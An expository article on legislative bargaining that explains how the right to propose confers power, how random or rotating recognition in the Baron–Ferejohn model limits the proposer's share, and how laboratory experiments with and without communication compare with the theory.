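# Random and Rotating Proposers in Legislative Bargaining as a Check on Proposal Power

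## How writing the proposal gives a committee member power

Legislative bargaining is the part of political economy that studies how a group decides by voting on proposals its own members write. The group may be a parliament dividing a budget, a committee settling the text of a bill, or governments negotiating a treaty before a deadline. Even when all members have an equal vote, only one at a time can make a proposal, and that member, the *proposer*, tends to do better than the others. Two remedies are to draw the proposer by lot or to let the members take turns. How well either works depends a good deal on other rules, above all on what happens after a proposal fails.

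### One proposal, three members

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must divide a dollar. Alice writes the only proposal and all three vote on it. Two yes votes pass it, and Alice's own vote counts. If it fails, everyone gets nothing. *Recognition probability in legislative bargaining* (Lee and Sethi, 2023) uses this situation as the last round of a slightly longer game.

We can solve this by working backward. If the proposal fails, Bob gets nothing, so he will vote yes if Alice offers him one cent. Alice can therefore offer Bob one cent and Carol nothing, and keep 99 cents for herself. Her vote and Bob's are enough to pass the proposal, even if Carol votes no.

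If Alice offers Bob nothing, he is indifferent between voting yes and no, so self-interest alone does not settle how he votes. But suppose he rejected zero and accepted any positive amount. With a perfectly divisible dollar, Alice could then improve on any positive offer by reducing it, so she would have no best proposal. Lee and Sethi note that the only equilibrium in this case is one where the proposer takes the whole budget. If the dollar can only be divided into whole cents, Alice may end up with either 99 or 100 cents.

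The *quota*, *q*, is the number of yes votes, including the proposer's, that a proposal needs from the *n* members. In this game, *q* is 2 and *n* is 3. The *reversion point* is what each member gets if no proposal passes, which here is zero. Alice proposes under a *closed rule*, meaning that the others vote on her text as she wrote it. Under an *open rule*, another member could amend it first.

The result also depends on what counts as a stable outcome. If Bob and Carol each plan to reject anything below 50 cents and Alice believes them, the best she can do is give one of them half. Nobody then gains by changing plans alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. But if Alice actually offered Bob ten cents and Carol voted no, Bob would lose ten cents by carrying out his threat. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats because it requires each member's plan to be best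 at every point the game could reach, including points that never come up in play. In the reasoning that finds it here, a player works out what everyone would rationally do after each possible move, then picks the move that leads to the best result. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, calls this backward induction.

Models of larger committees also need to assume that members vote as if their own vote decided the outcome. Without this assumption, even a generous offer could fail. In a group of five with a quota of three, if the four members other than the proposer all reject a proposal, none of them can save it by switching alone. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice and makes this assumption.

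A reversion point of zero makes Bob and Carol equally cheap, which hides part of the proposer's power. Suppose instead that failure leaves Alice with 30 cents, Bob with 20 and Carol with 40. Bob's vote now costs 20 cents and Carol's costs 40. Alice needs only one of them, so she pays Bob 20 and keeps 80. Alice and Bob form a *minimum winning coalition*, a group just large enough to pass the proposal. The difference between her share and that of the member whose vote she bought, 60 cents, is the *proposer premium*. Bob is no better off than if the proposal had failed, and Carol loses the 40 cents that failure would have left her. If the quota were three, Alice would have to pay both of them and would keep only 40 cents. She therefore profits both from making an offer nobody can revise and from being able to leave out the more expensive member. Romer and Rosenthal (1979) had already stressed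 in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* how much the reversion point matters to whoever sets the agenda.

Much of this also happens when people play for money in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues ran one-round games of this type, with unequal fallback payoffs, at Caltech and UC Irvine. At Caltech, 86 percent of proposals gave a meaningful share to just one other member, always the one with the lower fallback payoff, and proposers asked for an average of 77 percent in those proposals. At Irvine, 68 percent of proposals took that form, nearly all of them favoring the member with the lower fallback payoff, and the proposer's share in them averaged 70 percent. Proposers at both universities still earned less than the theory predicts.

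### When a failed proposal leads to another

Most committees can consider another proposal after rejecting one. A member therefore compares the current offer with what they expect to receive if it is rejected, which the theory calls their *continuation value*. This can differ greatly from their reversion payoff, as an example from Agranov and colleagues shows.

Suppose Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third. They all know the order, and none of them minds delay. If all three proposals fail, Alice gets 20 cents and Bob and Carol get 40 each (the amounts are illustrative). Working backwards shows that Carol's position is weaker than her good fallback and final proposal suggest.

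| Round | Proposer | What the other two expect if the proposal fails | Best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Carol | Alice 20, Bob 40 | Alice 20, Bob 0, Carol 80 |
| 2 | Bob | Alice 20, Carol 80 | Alice 20, Bob 80, Carol 0 |
| 1 | Alice | Bob 80, Carol 0 | Alice 100, Bob 0, Carol 0 |

Carol's strength in the third round makes her vote too expensive for Bob in the second, so he leaves her out. She therefore has nothing to gain by waiting in the first round, and Alice gets her vote without offering her anything. Agranov and colleagues show that Alice takes the entire dollar in this way whatever the fallback payoffs are, except when they are 50 cents each for Alice and Bob and nothing for Carol. This reasoning is demanding for real players. Carol may believe that her 40 cents protect her and vote no, and if Alice suspects this, she may offer Carol something.

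A payoff is usually worth less when agreement comes later. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps after a delay of one round. If Bob expects 50 cents in the next round and δ is 0.9, waiting is worth 45 cents to him today, so an offer of 45 cents will win his vote.

The same rule then covers every round of every such game. The proposer works out each other member's price, buys the *q* − 1 cheapest votes and keeps the rest. If *v* stands for what a member expects from the next round, the proposer's share of a dollar is

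1 − δ × (the sum of the *q* − 1 smallest values of *v* among the other members).

The proposer keeps less when anything improves the prospects, after a rejection, of the members who would accept the smallest shares. The right to propose next is often the most valuable of those prospects.

### Proposing, voting and blocking

A member can vote against a proposal but cannot replace it with a better one, so what the drafter must offer for that member's vote depends on what happens after a refusal. This holds whether the drafter is a person or an AI system. In the experiments of Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, a language model writes the only offer put to three voting agents. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a language model drafts joint statements from simulated lawmakers' positions.

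Keeping a proposal off the agenda is a different power from writing one. *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins's study of parties in the US House of Representatives, separates positive rights, which let their holder push a bill forward, from negative rights, which let their holder delay or stop one. In their example, a Democratic majority can keep any bill that would move policy to the right from reaching the floor. A committee chair might schedule no hearings, or the Speaker might let the bill wait. Every bill that comes to a vote then moves policy to the left, even though the party has not pressured anyone to vote a certain way and each bill may match the centre of the chamber's opinion exactly. Cox and McCubbins say the example overstates their theory, since some rightward changes would suit Democrats too, but it shows that a member can shape results without drafting anything. A lottery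 for the drafter's role would leave negative rights in place, so a hostile chair could still refuse to schedule the winner's bill.

In practice one person often holds both powers. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes a committee chair or party leader who decides which policies come up for a vote but still needs a majority to pass them. Needing a majority may not keep this person close to what most members want, because there may be no single option that most members prefer to every other. If Alice and Bob split the dollar equally, Alice and Carol both prefer 60 cents for Alice and 40 for Carol. Bob and Carol both prefer 45 for Bob and 55 for Carol to that. Alice and Bob then both prefer the equal split they started from. Each division loses to another, so none of them is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option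 in a two-way majority vote.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when a choice has several dimensions and members' preferences differ, such cycles generally run through almost the whole range of options. Someone who controls the order of the votes can therefore lead a majority, step by step, to almost any outcome, even one that every member likes less than some alternative. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues point out that the classic use of this result to manipulate a committee assumes that members judge each vote in isolation. Experienced legislators look further ahead. Even so, majority rule alone leaves a wide range of possible results, and the agenda has much influence over which one the committee reaches.

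### The question of who proposes

Voting theory before the late 1980s mostly did not explain where the agenda comes from. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, made the choice of proposer part of the model. In each round a rule selects one member to propose, which is called *recognition*, and a member's chance of being selected is their *recognition probability*. The proposer suggests how to divide a fixed budget, and the others vote. If the proposal falls short of the quota, the rule selects a proposer again. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) calls this the workhorse model of its field, and most later theory and experiments on proposal power extend or test it.

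A member's *expected share* is what that member would receive on average, calculated before anyone knows who will propose, and the *realised share* is what the member actually receives. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, observe that in the basic Baron–Ferejohn game, where every member is equally likely to propose, expected shares are equal but realised shares are sharply skewed towards whoever the lottery picks. Judging whether choosing the proposer by lot or by turn makes a committee fairer therefore involves two separate tests, because the method could reduce what one drafter gains in a single decision, what that drafter gains over many decisions, or both.

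Suppose the three-member committee divides nine separate dollars, each by a single closed-rule proposal, with nothing for anyone if it fails. If Alice always drafts, she collects all nine dollars. If the members take turns, each collects exactly three. If they draw lots every time, each can expect three dollars, but a given member has about a 3 percent chance of never drafting in nine draws, and about a 30 percent chance if there are only three. Lots and turns both remove Alice's long-run advantage, but whoever drafts a given proposal still keeps the whole dollar.

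To change that, the selection rule has to change what a voter can expect after voting no. There must be another round, and someone else must have a chance to write the next proposal. If Alice wrote every proposal until time ran out, Bob would gain nothing by rejecting the first. If a new draw might make Bob the next proposer, he will want something in exchange for his vote even when his reversion payoff is zero. How much Alice has to offer then depends on how likely he is to be drawn and whether another member would accept less.

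## What an equal lottery for the proposer's role changes

In the basic Baron–Ferejohn game, every member has the same chance of writing the next proposal, at the start and after each rejection. The members divide a dollar under a closed rule and get nothing if they never agree. They care only about their own shares and are risk-neutral, so they value a one-in-three chance of a dollar the same as a certain third of a dollar.

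### The price of a vote

The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) begin with a version that lasts at most two rounds. In the second round, whoever wins the draw is in the position of Alice in the one-proposal game and keeps the whole dollar. Before that draw, each member has a 1/*n* chance of winning it and so expects 1/*n* of a dollar. Seen from the first round, waiting is worth δ/*n*, and a member will vote for any proposal that offers at least that much. If Alice wins the first draw, she needs *q* − 1 votes besides her own. She pays δ/*n* for each and keeps

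1 − δ(*q* − 1)/*n*.

With three members and δ at 0.9, waiting is worth 30 cents. Alice offers Bob 30 cents and Carol nothing, and keeps 70.

Many committees have no fixed last round, so there is no end to work backward from. Researchers usually look for a *stationary equilibrium* instead, in which members act the same way whenever the same choices lie ahead, whatever anyone offered before. After each rejection the members face the same game as at the start, so their prospects must be the same each time. Squintani uses this in *Models of Elections* to solve the game with unlimited rounds.

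Let *v* be what each member expects at the start of a round. A vote then costs δ*v*. Each member has a 1/*n* chance of proposing, which pays 1 − (*q* − 1)δ*v*, and a (*q* − 1)/*n* chance of being one of the proposer's partners, which pays δ*v*. Adding these up gives

*v* = (1/*n*) × [1 − (*q* − 1)δ*v*] + [(*q* − 1)/*n*] × δ*v*.

The terms in δ*v* cancel, which leaves *v* = 1/*n*. This makes sense because the members divide the whole dollar in the first round and all have the same prospects. A vote costs δ/*n*, as it did with two rounds, and the proposer's share is also the same, so one further draw is enough to produce the full effect.

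Alice also keeps more by buying the votes she needs than she would get from an offer that fails, which would leave her with the same prospect as everyone else, worth δ/*n*. She therefore makes an acceptable offer at once. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) describes immediate agreement as a standard result under a closed rule.

The derivation assumes that proposers pick their partners at random. Suppose instead that, among three patient members, Alice and Carol always choose Bob, while Bob chooses Alice. At the prices above, Bob gets two thirds of the dollar when he proposes and one third when he does not, which averages 44 cents. Carol averages 22. But then Bob's vote costs twice as much as Carol's, so Alice would do better to buy Carol's. This kind of favouritism therefore cannot last when everyone has the same chance of proposing. The members could still follow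 a fixed pattern in which Alice picks Bob, Bob picks Carol and Carol picks Alice, since each of them would then expect a third. *Veto players and equilibrium uniqueness in the Baron–Ferejohn model* (2016) proves more generally that several sets of strategies can lead to the same expected payoffs.

The table gives the results under simple majority. Except in the last column, the figures are for members so patient that δ is almost 1.

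| Members | Votes needed | Proposer's share | Each partner's share | Members who get nothing | Proposer's share if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 2 | 0.640 |
| 101 | 51 | 0.505 | 0.010 | 50 | 0.554 |

Squintani states in the notes that the proposer's payoff rises with the number of legislators, but by the formula it falls, from two thirds towards a half. The proposer premium, 1 − δ*q*/*n*, does rise. For patient members, it is 33 cents in a committee of three and almost 50 cents in a committee of 101. The proposer's payoff also rises relative to an equal share, from twice that share in the committee of three to 51 times that share in the committee of 101.

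Britz and Gersbach explain the premium by discounting, since members who dislike delay hesitate to reject an offer. The premium also comes from the proposer's power to leave some members out, because anyone who votes no risks being excluded next time. Without discounting, this power alone would produce a premium of 1 − *q*/*n*. In a three-member committee with δ at 0.9, the premium is 40 cents, of which about 33 come from the power to exclude a member and about 7 from discounting.

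### Comparison with a permanent proposer

Now suppose that Alice writes every proposal, however many fail, and that the members again play a stationary equilibrium. Let *a* be her share. Bob and Carol can expect at most 1 − *a* between them, so one of them expects no more than (1 − *a*)/2. Alice needs only one of their votes, so she can keep at least 1 − (1 − *a*)/2, even if nobody minds delay. If *a* were 60 cents, she could keep 80, and if it were 80, she could keep 90. She can improve on any share smaller than the whole dollar, so *a* must be the whole dollar.

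The same reasoning applies to any committee that does not require unanimity, because the proposer can always leave out the member whose vote requires the largest share. Ali and colleagues likewise treat it as certain that a permanent proposer can take everything. Compared with that outcome, an equal lottery reduces the proposer's share by a third of the dollar in a patient committee of three and by almost half of the dollar in a very large one, but the proposer still gets more than all the other members combined.

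The lottery weakens the proposer only if a rejection leads to a new draw. If a committee chooses its drafter by lot and then lets the same person keep revising until something passes, the lottery makes access to the role fair without weakening whoever holds it.

### Expected and realised shares

Kim (2019), in *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, points out that random recognition lets a fair-minded chair guarantee fairness before the draw but not after it. In the three-member committee with patient members, Alice's expected share is 1/3 of the dollar, but she is equally likely to end up with 2/3, 1/3 or nothing.

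The standard deviation measures how far a result typically lies from its average. Two of Alice's three possible shares are 1/3 away from her average and the third equals it, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2/27, or about 0.27. In the one-proposal game, where the winner of the draw takes everything, it would be 0.47. The prospect of another draw therefore reduces both the proposer's share and the inequality within a single decision.

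Repetition reduces inequality in members' average shares further. If the committee divides 100 separate dollars, with a new lottery for each and no connection between the decisions, the standard deviation of a member's average share falls by a factor of ten, the square root of 100, to about 2.7 cents. Around 95 times in 100, a member's average will lie between 28 and 39 cents. Differences in total winnings still grow, since the standard deviation of a member's total rises from 27 cents after one decision to about $2.72 after a hundred. But the total itself grows much faster, so relative differences shrink.

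Repeated equal lotteries even out members' shares more when the decisions are about equally important and the committee is small compared with the number of decisions. If 99 decisions are worth a dollar each and one is worth $100, the standard deviation of a member's share of the total is about 0.14, five times as high as with equal stakes, because the lottery for the $100 decision counts for more than the other 99 combined. In a committee of 101, each member has about a 37 percent chance of never proposing in 100 decisions, and the standard deviation of a member's average share is still about half of an equal share.

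Members' shares cannot average out over repeated draws when the committee makes a single irreversible decision, such as where to build a dam or how to divide the proceeds of a one-off sale. In the three-member committee, one member gets nothing, and no later draw can make up for it, even though all three had an equal chance of proposing. If the committee can split the decision into four parts of equal value and draw a new proposer for each, the standard deviation of a member's share falls by half, to about 0.14, but many decisions cannot be split this way.

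A member who dislikes risk will also accept a smaller share to avoid a new draw. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the square root of a member's share of a dollar, so that the first 25 cents are worth as much as the next 75. In a patient three-member committee, the proposer can then win a vote with 20 cents instead of 33 and keep 80 cents. A voter values a certain 20 cents exactly as much as a new lottery with equal chances of 80 cents, 20 cents and nothing. The lottery is therefore a weaker check on the proposer when members are cautious, as they may well be when the decision is large and final.

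### When the chances of proposing next are different

The δ/*n* share that a proposer offers for a vote depends on each member having a 1/*n* chance of proposing after a rejection, whatever happened before. In practice, a member whose proposal has just failed may be more or less likely than the others to propose next.

Kim studies a rule under which nobody proposes again until everyone else has had a turn. Take five members, simple majority and at most five rounds. Alice, the first proposer, cannot propose in the second round, and she will then expect so little from later rounds that the next proposer can win her vote without offering her anything. If Alice's proposal fails, the other four therefore expect a quarter of the dollar each instead of a fifth. Alice has to offer δ/4 to two of them and keeps 1 − δ/2, which is about 50 cents if the members are patient, compared with about 60 under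 independent draws. If a new cycle of turns begins whenever everyone has proposed without success, her share lies between these two figures.

The opposite kind of dependence makes the proposer stronger. Suppose that in a patient committee of three, a proposer whose offer fails has a chance *r* of proposing again, and the other two split the remaining chance equally. By the same method as before, the price of a vote is 2(1 − *r*)/(5 − 3*r*). The proposer keeps 60 cents if *r* is zero, 67 if it is one third (which makes the draws independent), 78 if it is two thirds, and 91 if it is nine tenths. A chair who usually lets the original drafter try again can therefore undo most of the lottery's effect, even if the same members remain eligible for it.

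Equal chances of proposing also matter, because members with different chances will generally require different shares to vote for a proposal. The timing of the draw matters as well. If the committee announces the next proposer before it votes on the current proposal, most members know they will not be next and will settle for less. Ali and colleagues show that under majority rule this is enough to give the current proposer the whole dollar.

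Finally, the model assumes that passing a proposal ends the bargaining and that a failed proposal never changes what the members can fall back on. Many budgets work differently, since last year's allocation often continues until the members agree on a new one. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (Kalandrakis 2007) analyses a committee that divides a new dollar in every period and repeats the previous division if a proposal fails. Members must consider how today's vote will affect later bargaining, so the share a proposer must offer to win a vote is no longer simply δ/*n*.

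### Whether other divisions could be stable

A more basic objection concerns the assumption of stationarity. Baron and Ferejohn state in Proposition 2 that if members may respond to what others did in the past, every possible division of the dollar is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium, provided there are at least five members and δ is above (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* − 1)). This threshold is 0.875 with five members and 0.515 with 101. The proposition does not cover three members, because δ would have to be above 1.25, which is impossible.

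Suppose that Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve all expect Eve to receive the whole dollar, whoever proposes, and let δ be 0.9. Alice wins the draw and instead proposes 40 cents for herself and 30 each for Bob and Carol. The members plan to reject this and have the next proposer propose 40 cents for Bob, 30 each for Dan and Eve, and nothing for Alice. Bob votes no because 40 cents in the next round is worth 36 today, more than the 30 Alice offered him. Dan and Eve vote no because she offered them nothing, so the proposal fails. Anyone who then refuses to carry out the punishment is punished next. Alice gains nothing by deviating, so she may as well propose the whole dollar for Eve.

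The other members can use some punishment of this kind whatever Alice proposes. The three lowest offers to the other four members can total at most 75 cents. If those three members refuse, they can share a whole dollar in the next round, which is worth 90 cents to them today.

The same method can support an equal split, which gives the proposer no advantage, or a division that gives everything to a powerful chair regardless of who wins the lottery. The rules alone therefore do not guarantee that an equal lottery will bring the proposer's share down to between a half and two thirds. That share also depends on how the members respond to each other's past behaviour.

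According to the class notes on Baron and Ferejohn's paper, these arrangements require members to know the complete history of the bargaining, which is unrealistic if some of them lose their seats and newcomers replace them. The notes add that the threat of punishment is only weakly credible when a member is indifferent about enforcing it.

Baron and Kalai turned the preference for simpler behaviour into a formal argument, first in *Dividing a Cake by Majority* (1990) and then in *The Simplest Equilibrium of a Majority-Rule Division Game* (1993). They measure a strategy's complexity by representing it as an automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Unlike a stationary strategy, a strategy that punishes deviation requires a record of whether someone has deviated and who it was. By this measure, the simplest equilibria of the majority-rule game are the Baron–Ferejohn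 equilibria.

This is a good reason to start with the stationary equilibrium, but it does not show that real committees will play it. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017), in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, prove that if members are sufficiently patient, strategies that depend only on the current and previous rounds can support any division, with everyone accepting it immediately. Such strategies require remembering only the last round, which most people can do. A stationary strategy can also be hard to work out, even though it needs no memory. Ali and colleagues point out that when members differ in power or preferences, the standard equilibrium requires proposers to choose partners with carefully calibrated probabilities.

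Another doubt is whether the stationary approach itself gives a single answer. Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proves that each member's expected payoff is the same in every stationary equilibrium whenever agreement requires less than unanimity, even if members differ in their patience and in their chances of proposing. The proof does not exclude equilibria with punishments, so it only partly answers the objection.

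Eraslan's result also depends on the members dividing a fixed amount. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, gives an example in which the amount depends on who joins the deal. Three members have equal chances of proposing, δ is 0.9 and any two can make a deal. A deal between members 2 and 3 is worth a dollar, but any deal that includes member 1 is worth 40 cents. A proposer may pass. This game has three different sets of stationary payoffs.

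In one of them, the votes of members 2 and 3 cost about 43 cents each. Member 1 has only 40 cents to divide, so member 1 cannot afford either vote and passes. Members 2 and 3 then both keep their good prospects for the next round, which is why their votes are expensive. In another, the votes cost about 35 cents. Member 1 can afford one of them and makes a deal, which leaves either member 2 or member 3 with nothing. That risk keeps their votes cheap. Each pattern sustains itself. In the third, which lies between them, member 1 makes a deal a third of the time. If a deal with member 1 were worth between 43 cents and a dollar, passing would no longer make sense and there would again be only one set of payoffs. Evdokimov's general theorem confirms Eraslan's result for the case of a fixed dollar. The example matters more for settings like government formation, where the value of an agreement may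 depend on the abilities of those who join it.

The weight to give the stationary prediction therefore depends on the committee. It fits best where members come and go, or where they cannot easily tell who broke an understanding. It is less convincing for a small standing committee whose members meet every week and remember how the others behaved. This complicates the case for lotteries, because good and bad luck would even out fastest in that kind of committee. Its members might use their memory of past votes to enforce equal shares, or to protect someone who already dominates.

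Even the three-member committee, which Proposition 2 leaves out, may have more than one kind of outcome. Stationary theory predicts that the proposer will offer one member δ/3 of the dollar, offer the other nothing and win approval at once. Laboratory subjects often make different offers and sometimes reject proposals before reaching agreement. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Majoritarian Bargaining* examines how far such behaviour is compatible with rational play when members can base their choices on past play.

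## How large the proposer's advantage is in laboratories and legislatures

People who play the equal-lottery game for money in a laboratory mostly behave as the stationary equilibrium describes, but proposers keep much less than it predicts. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, collected data from all majority-rule Baron–Ferejohn experiments through 2018. They analysed closed-rule games in which every member has the same expected share, with three group sizes and six discount factors from 0.5 to 1. Minimum winning coalitions were the most common, proposers demanded more than the other members, and most groups agreed without delay.

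The size of the advantage fits the theory less well. In a working-paper version of the study, Baranski and Morton (2020) estimated the formula for the proposer's share directly from the data and found little support for it. Under the formula, proposers should keep less when members are more patient. In the published analysis, this pattern appeared only after participants had played 13 games in groups of three or 11 in groups of five. The evidence for it was still fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a pattern that strong about 8 times in 100.

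### Observed and predicted shares

In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003), groups of three subjects divided $30, a sum that did not shrink with delay. Each subject cast a bloc of votes, as a disciplined party would. In one version, every bloc had 33 votes and the same chance of proposing. In another, two blocs had 45 votes and the third had 9, but all three still had equal chances of proposing. A further version kept those unequal blocs and made each one's chance of proposing proportional to its votes.

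Any two blocs formed a majority in all of these versions, so 9 votes were as useful as 45. The Baron–Ferejohn model therefore predicts that the proposer always keeps two thirds of the money. Under Gamson's law, a rival rule from political science, coalition partners share benefits in proportion to the votes they contribute, so a bloc of 45 would take five sixths of the money in a deal with the bloc of 9.

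In the proposals that passed, proposers kept 49 to 55 percent on average, with little difference between the versions. These shares count against Gamson's law, but they are also 12 to 18 percentage points below the Baron–Ferejohn prediction. When Frechette and colleagues halved the money after each rejection, the predicted share rose to five sixths. Proposers' actual share also rose, but by much less than predicted.

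In *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman (2014) found a similar gap in groups of five. UCLA students divided 250 tokens, which shrank by 20 percent after each rejection, and joined a new group for every game. The stationary equilibrium gives the proposer 170 tokens and two partners 40 each. In the last five of 15 games, proposers whose first proposal passed kept 110 on average. Agranov and Tergiman also report results from an earlier five-member experiment by Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer and a later three-member experiment by Baranski and Kagel.

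The raw percentages are hard to compare because an equal share is a third of the budget in some of these committees and a fifth in others. The last column of the table therefore divides the proposer's actual gain over an equal share by the gain the theory predicts. Zero means that proposing brings no advantage, and 100 percent means that the advantage is as large as predicted.

| Experiment | Members | δ | Predicted share | Observed share | Gain obtained |
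|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frechette and colleagues, equal blocs, first-time subjects | 3 | 1 | 67% | 49% | 47% |
| Frechette and colleagues, equal blocs, experienced subjects | 3 | 1 | 67% | 55% | 65% |
| Baranski and Kagel, no talking | 3 | 1 | 67% | 49% | 46% |
| Baranski and Kagel, with talking | 3 | 1 | 67% | 59–63% | 76–90% |
| Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer | 5 | 0.8 | 68% | about 40% | about 42% |
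| Agranov and Tergiman, no talking | 5 | 0.8 | 68% | 44% | 50% |
| Agranov and Tergiman, with talking | 5 | 0.8 | 68% | 58% | 78% |

When members cannot talk, proposers mostly get about half of the extra money that the theory gives them. An equal lottery with a new draw after each rejection therefore seems to restrain the proposer more in the laboratory than in theory. In the one-proposal games at Caltech and UC Irvine, where a rejection led straight to the fallback payoffs, proposers who sought only one other member's vote asked for 70 to 77 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, because those games had different fallback payoffs and different subjects.

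Some of what proposers gain in the laboratory may come simply from going first, so their larger share is also not enough to confirm the Baron–Ferejohn explanation. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes a comparison with another procedure, in which members take turns naming the share they want until a majority's demands fit within the budget. In theory, the first member to speak has no advantage under this procedure. In five-member groups with equal votes, that member still received more than the other coalition members, although the gap was smaller than under the Baron–Ferejohn rules.

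### Rejection, fairness and retaliation

Proposers who asked for the full predicted share often lost the vote. In the experiment by Frechette and colleagues, only 11 or 12 percent of proposals matched the equilibrium. When these came to a vote, about half passed among first-time subjects and about a third among experienced ones.

An experienced proposer has good reason to ask for less. Suppose a failed proposal leaves the proposer with average prospects, worth $10. Asking for $20 and succeeding a third of the time is then worth about $13.30. Offering someone half of the money is worth about $14.80, because experienced voters rejected only 4 percent of offers between $14.50 and $15. Frechette and colleagues likewise conclude that proposers would earn the most by making offers close to those the subjects made.

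This caution can be profitable even if the average voter is no more demanding than the theory assumes. Suppose that in a patient committee of three, half of the voters will accept 25 cents and the other half insist on 42. The average is almost exactly the predicted third of a dollar, but Alice cannot tell which kind of voter Bob is. If she offers 25 cents, she has an even chance of keeping 75 and otherwise returns to the lottery, so the offer is worth about 54 cents to her on average. If she offers 42, she keeps 58 for certain. She therefore offers 42 and keeps 9 cents less than she would if every voter accepted a third. Agranov and Tergiman quote a related study by Frechette and colleagues, which found that average willingness to accept was reasonably close to the prediction, but voters differed so much that proposers had to offer substantially more.

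Fairness might explain why some voters hold out, but sympathy for the member who gets nothing seems to matter little. In the bloc experiment, subjects voted almost entirely according to their own share. Leaving someone out made no measurable difference, and the proposer's share mattered in only one of the six sets of results. Only 5 to 7 percent of offers divided the money equally among all three members. Subjects did seem to have a view of what a coalition partner deserves. They almost always rejected offers of less than a third of the money, and often rejected offers between a third and just under a half, although in theory a third should be enough.

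An experiment by Breitmoser and Tan, also described in the survey, gives another reason to doubt that voters only calculate the value of waiting. One group of subjects played the usual game, with δ at 0.95. Another group played a single round in which, if the proposal was rejected, they received what the first game would have been worth after a rejection. People who care only about money should behave the same way in both games, but the two groups behaved quite differently. The best-fitting explanation was a form of altruism in which people become more generous once their own payoff passes a reference point.

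On the other hand, Fréchette and Vespa varied the cost of delay and found that about 90 percent of votes fit the theory, which predicts that members accept offers worth at least as much as waiting and reject smaller ones. These results are compatible because many offers lie well above or below the value of waiting, where votes are easy to predict. The departures from the theory that matter most to a proposer involve offers close to that value, since these offers would secure the full predicted share.

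Baranski and Morton find in the pooled data that members punish failed proposers and their supporters in later rounds. In groups of three, a failed proposer normally has no supporters to punish, because one yes vote besides the proposer's would have passed the proposal.

Suppose that Alice's proposal fails in a patient committee of three, and that Bob and Carol will leave her out of their own proposals in the next round only. If a partner still gets a third of the dollar in that round, Alice's expected share after the failure falls from 33 cents to 22, because she gets something only if she is drawn as proposer again. Bob's and Carol's expected shares rise to 39 cents each. Alice must therefore offer 39 cents instead of 33 to win a vote, and she keeps 61 instead of 67. She also loses more if she offers too little and her proposal fails. If members expect this retaliation, it makes a new draw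 a stronger check on the proposer.

Not every experiment shows retaliation. When games in the bloc experiment went to a second round, Frechette and colleagues did not detect new proposers avoiding the member whose proposal had just failed. Baranski and Morton treat this result as an exception and mention another experiment in which teams of subjects openly discussed retaliating and then did so. The pooled data cover many more games, so they are better evidence of the general tendency. They also strengthen the doubts about stationarity, since retaliation is a response to past behaviour.

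### What changes when members can talk

Members of real committees usually talk before they vote. Agranov and Tergiman let 110 of their subjects do the same. After a proposer was drawn, any member could send messages to any of the others, privately or publicly, until the proposer submitted a proposal. Promises were not binding. In the stationary equilibrium these messages make no difference, because a member who had promised to accept less than the value of waiting would still vote no.

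Proposers' average share rose from 110 tokens to 144 when members could exchange messages. This was surprising because conversation had tended to produce more equal divisions in two-person bargaining. By the end, fewer than 5 percent of the other members appealed to fairness in a given game. They mainly used the messages to name a price for their vote. In the last five games, at least one member did so in 93 percent of conversations, usually in private and often without being asked.

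The stated prices ranged from 30 to 75 tokens, with many at 50, so proposers learned which members would accept less. Members voted for offers that met their stated price 96 percent of the time, so proposers could mostly trust these statements. A member's chance of a place in the coalition depended on having one of the two lowest prices, rather than on the exact amount. Prices fell by about 10 tokens between the early games and the last one. Agranov and Tergiman attribute this to competition for places, although being left out of the previous coalition lowered a member's next price by less than one token on average.

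Without talk, proposers received 60 tokens less than predicted. Talk reduced that gap by 34 tokens, probably in large part by reducing uncertainty about what voters would accept, but perhaps not entirely, because it also let members undercut each other. Most of the remaining 26-token gap arose because proposers gave closer to 50 tokens for each vote than the predicted 40. Giving 50 tokens for each of two votes leaves the proposer with 150. If 6 percent of proposers instead divide the tokens equally, as happened in the last five games, the average proposer receives 144.

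Practice alone did not have this effect. Another 30 subjects played 30 games without talking, and proposers kept an average of 105 tokens in the last 15 games. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer tried to speed up learning by adding a graduate student who followed a computer program. The program proposed large shares for the proposer and accepted any offer at least as high as the equilibrium one. After more than 20 games, proposers still kept an average of only $12 out of $25, compared with a prediction of $17, even though the program's own proposals raised the average.

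A lottery may therefore restrain a proposer less when committee members can negotiate privately after the draw than when they cannot communicate. This depends on the proposer not needing every vote. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, found that talk reduced the proposer's advantage when every member had to agree.

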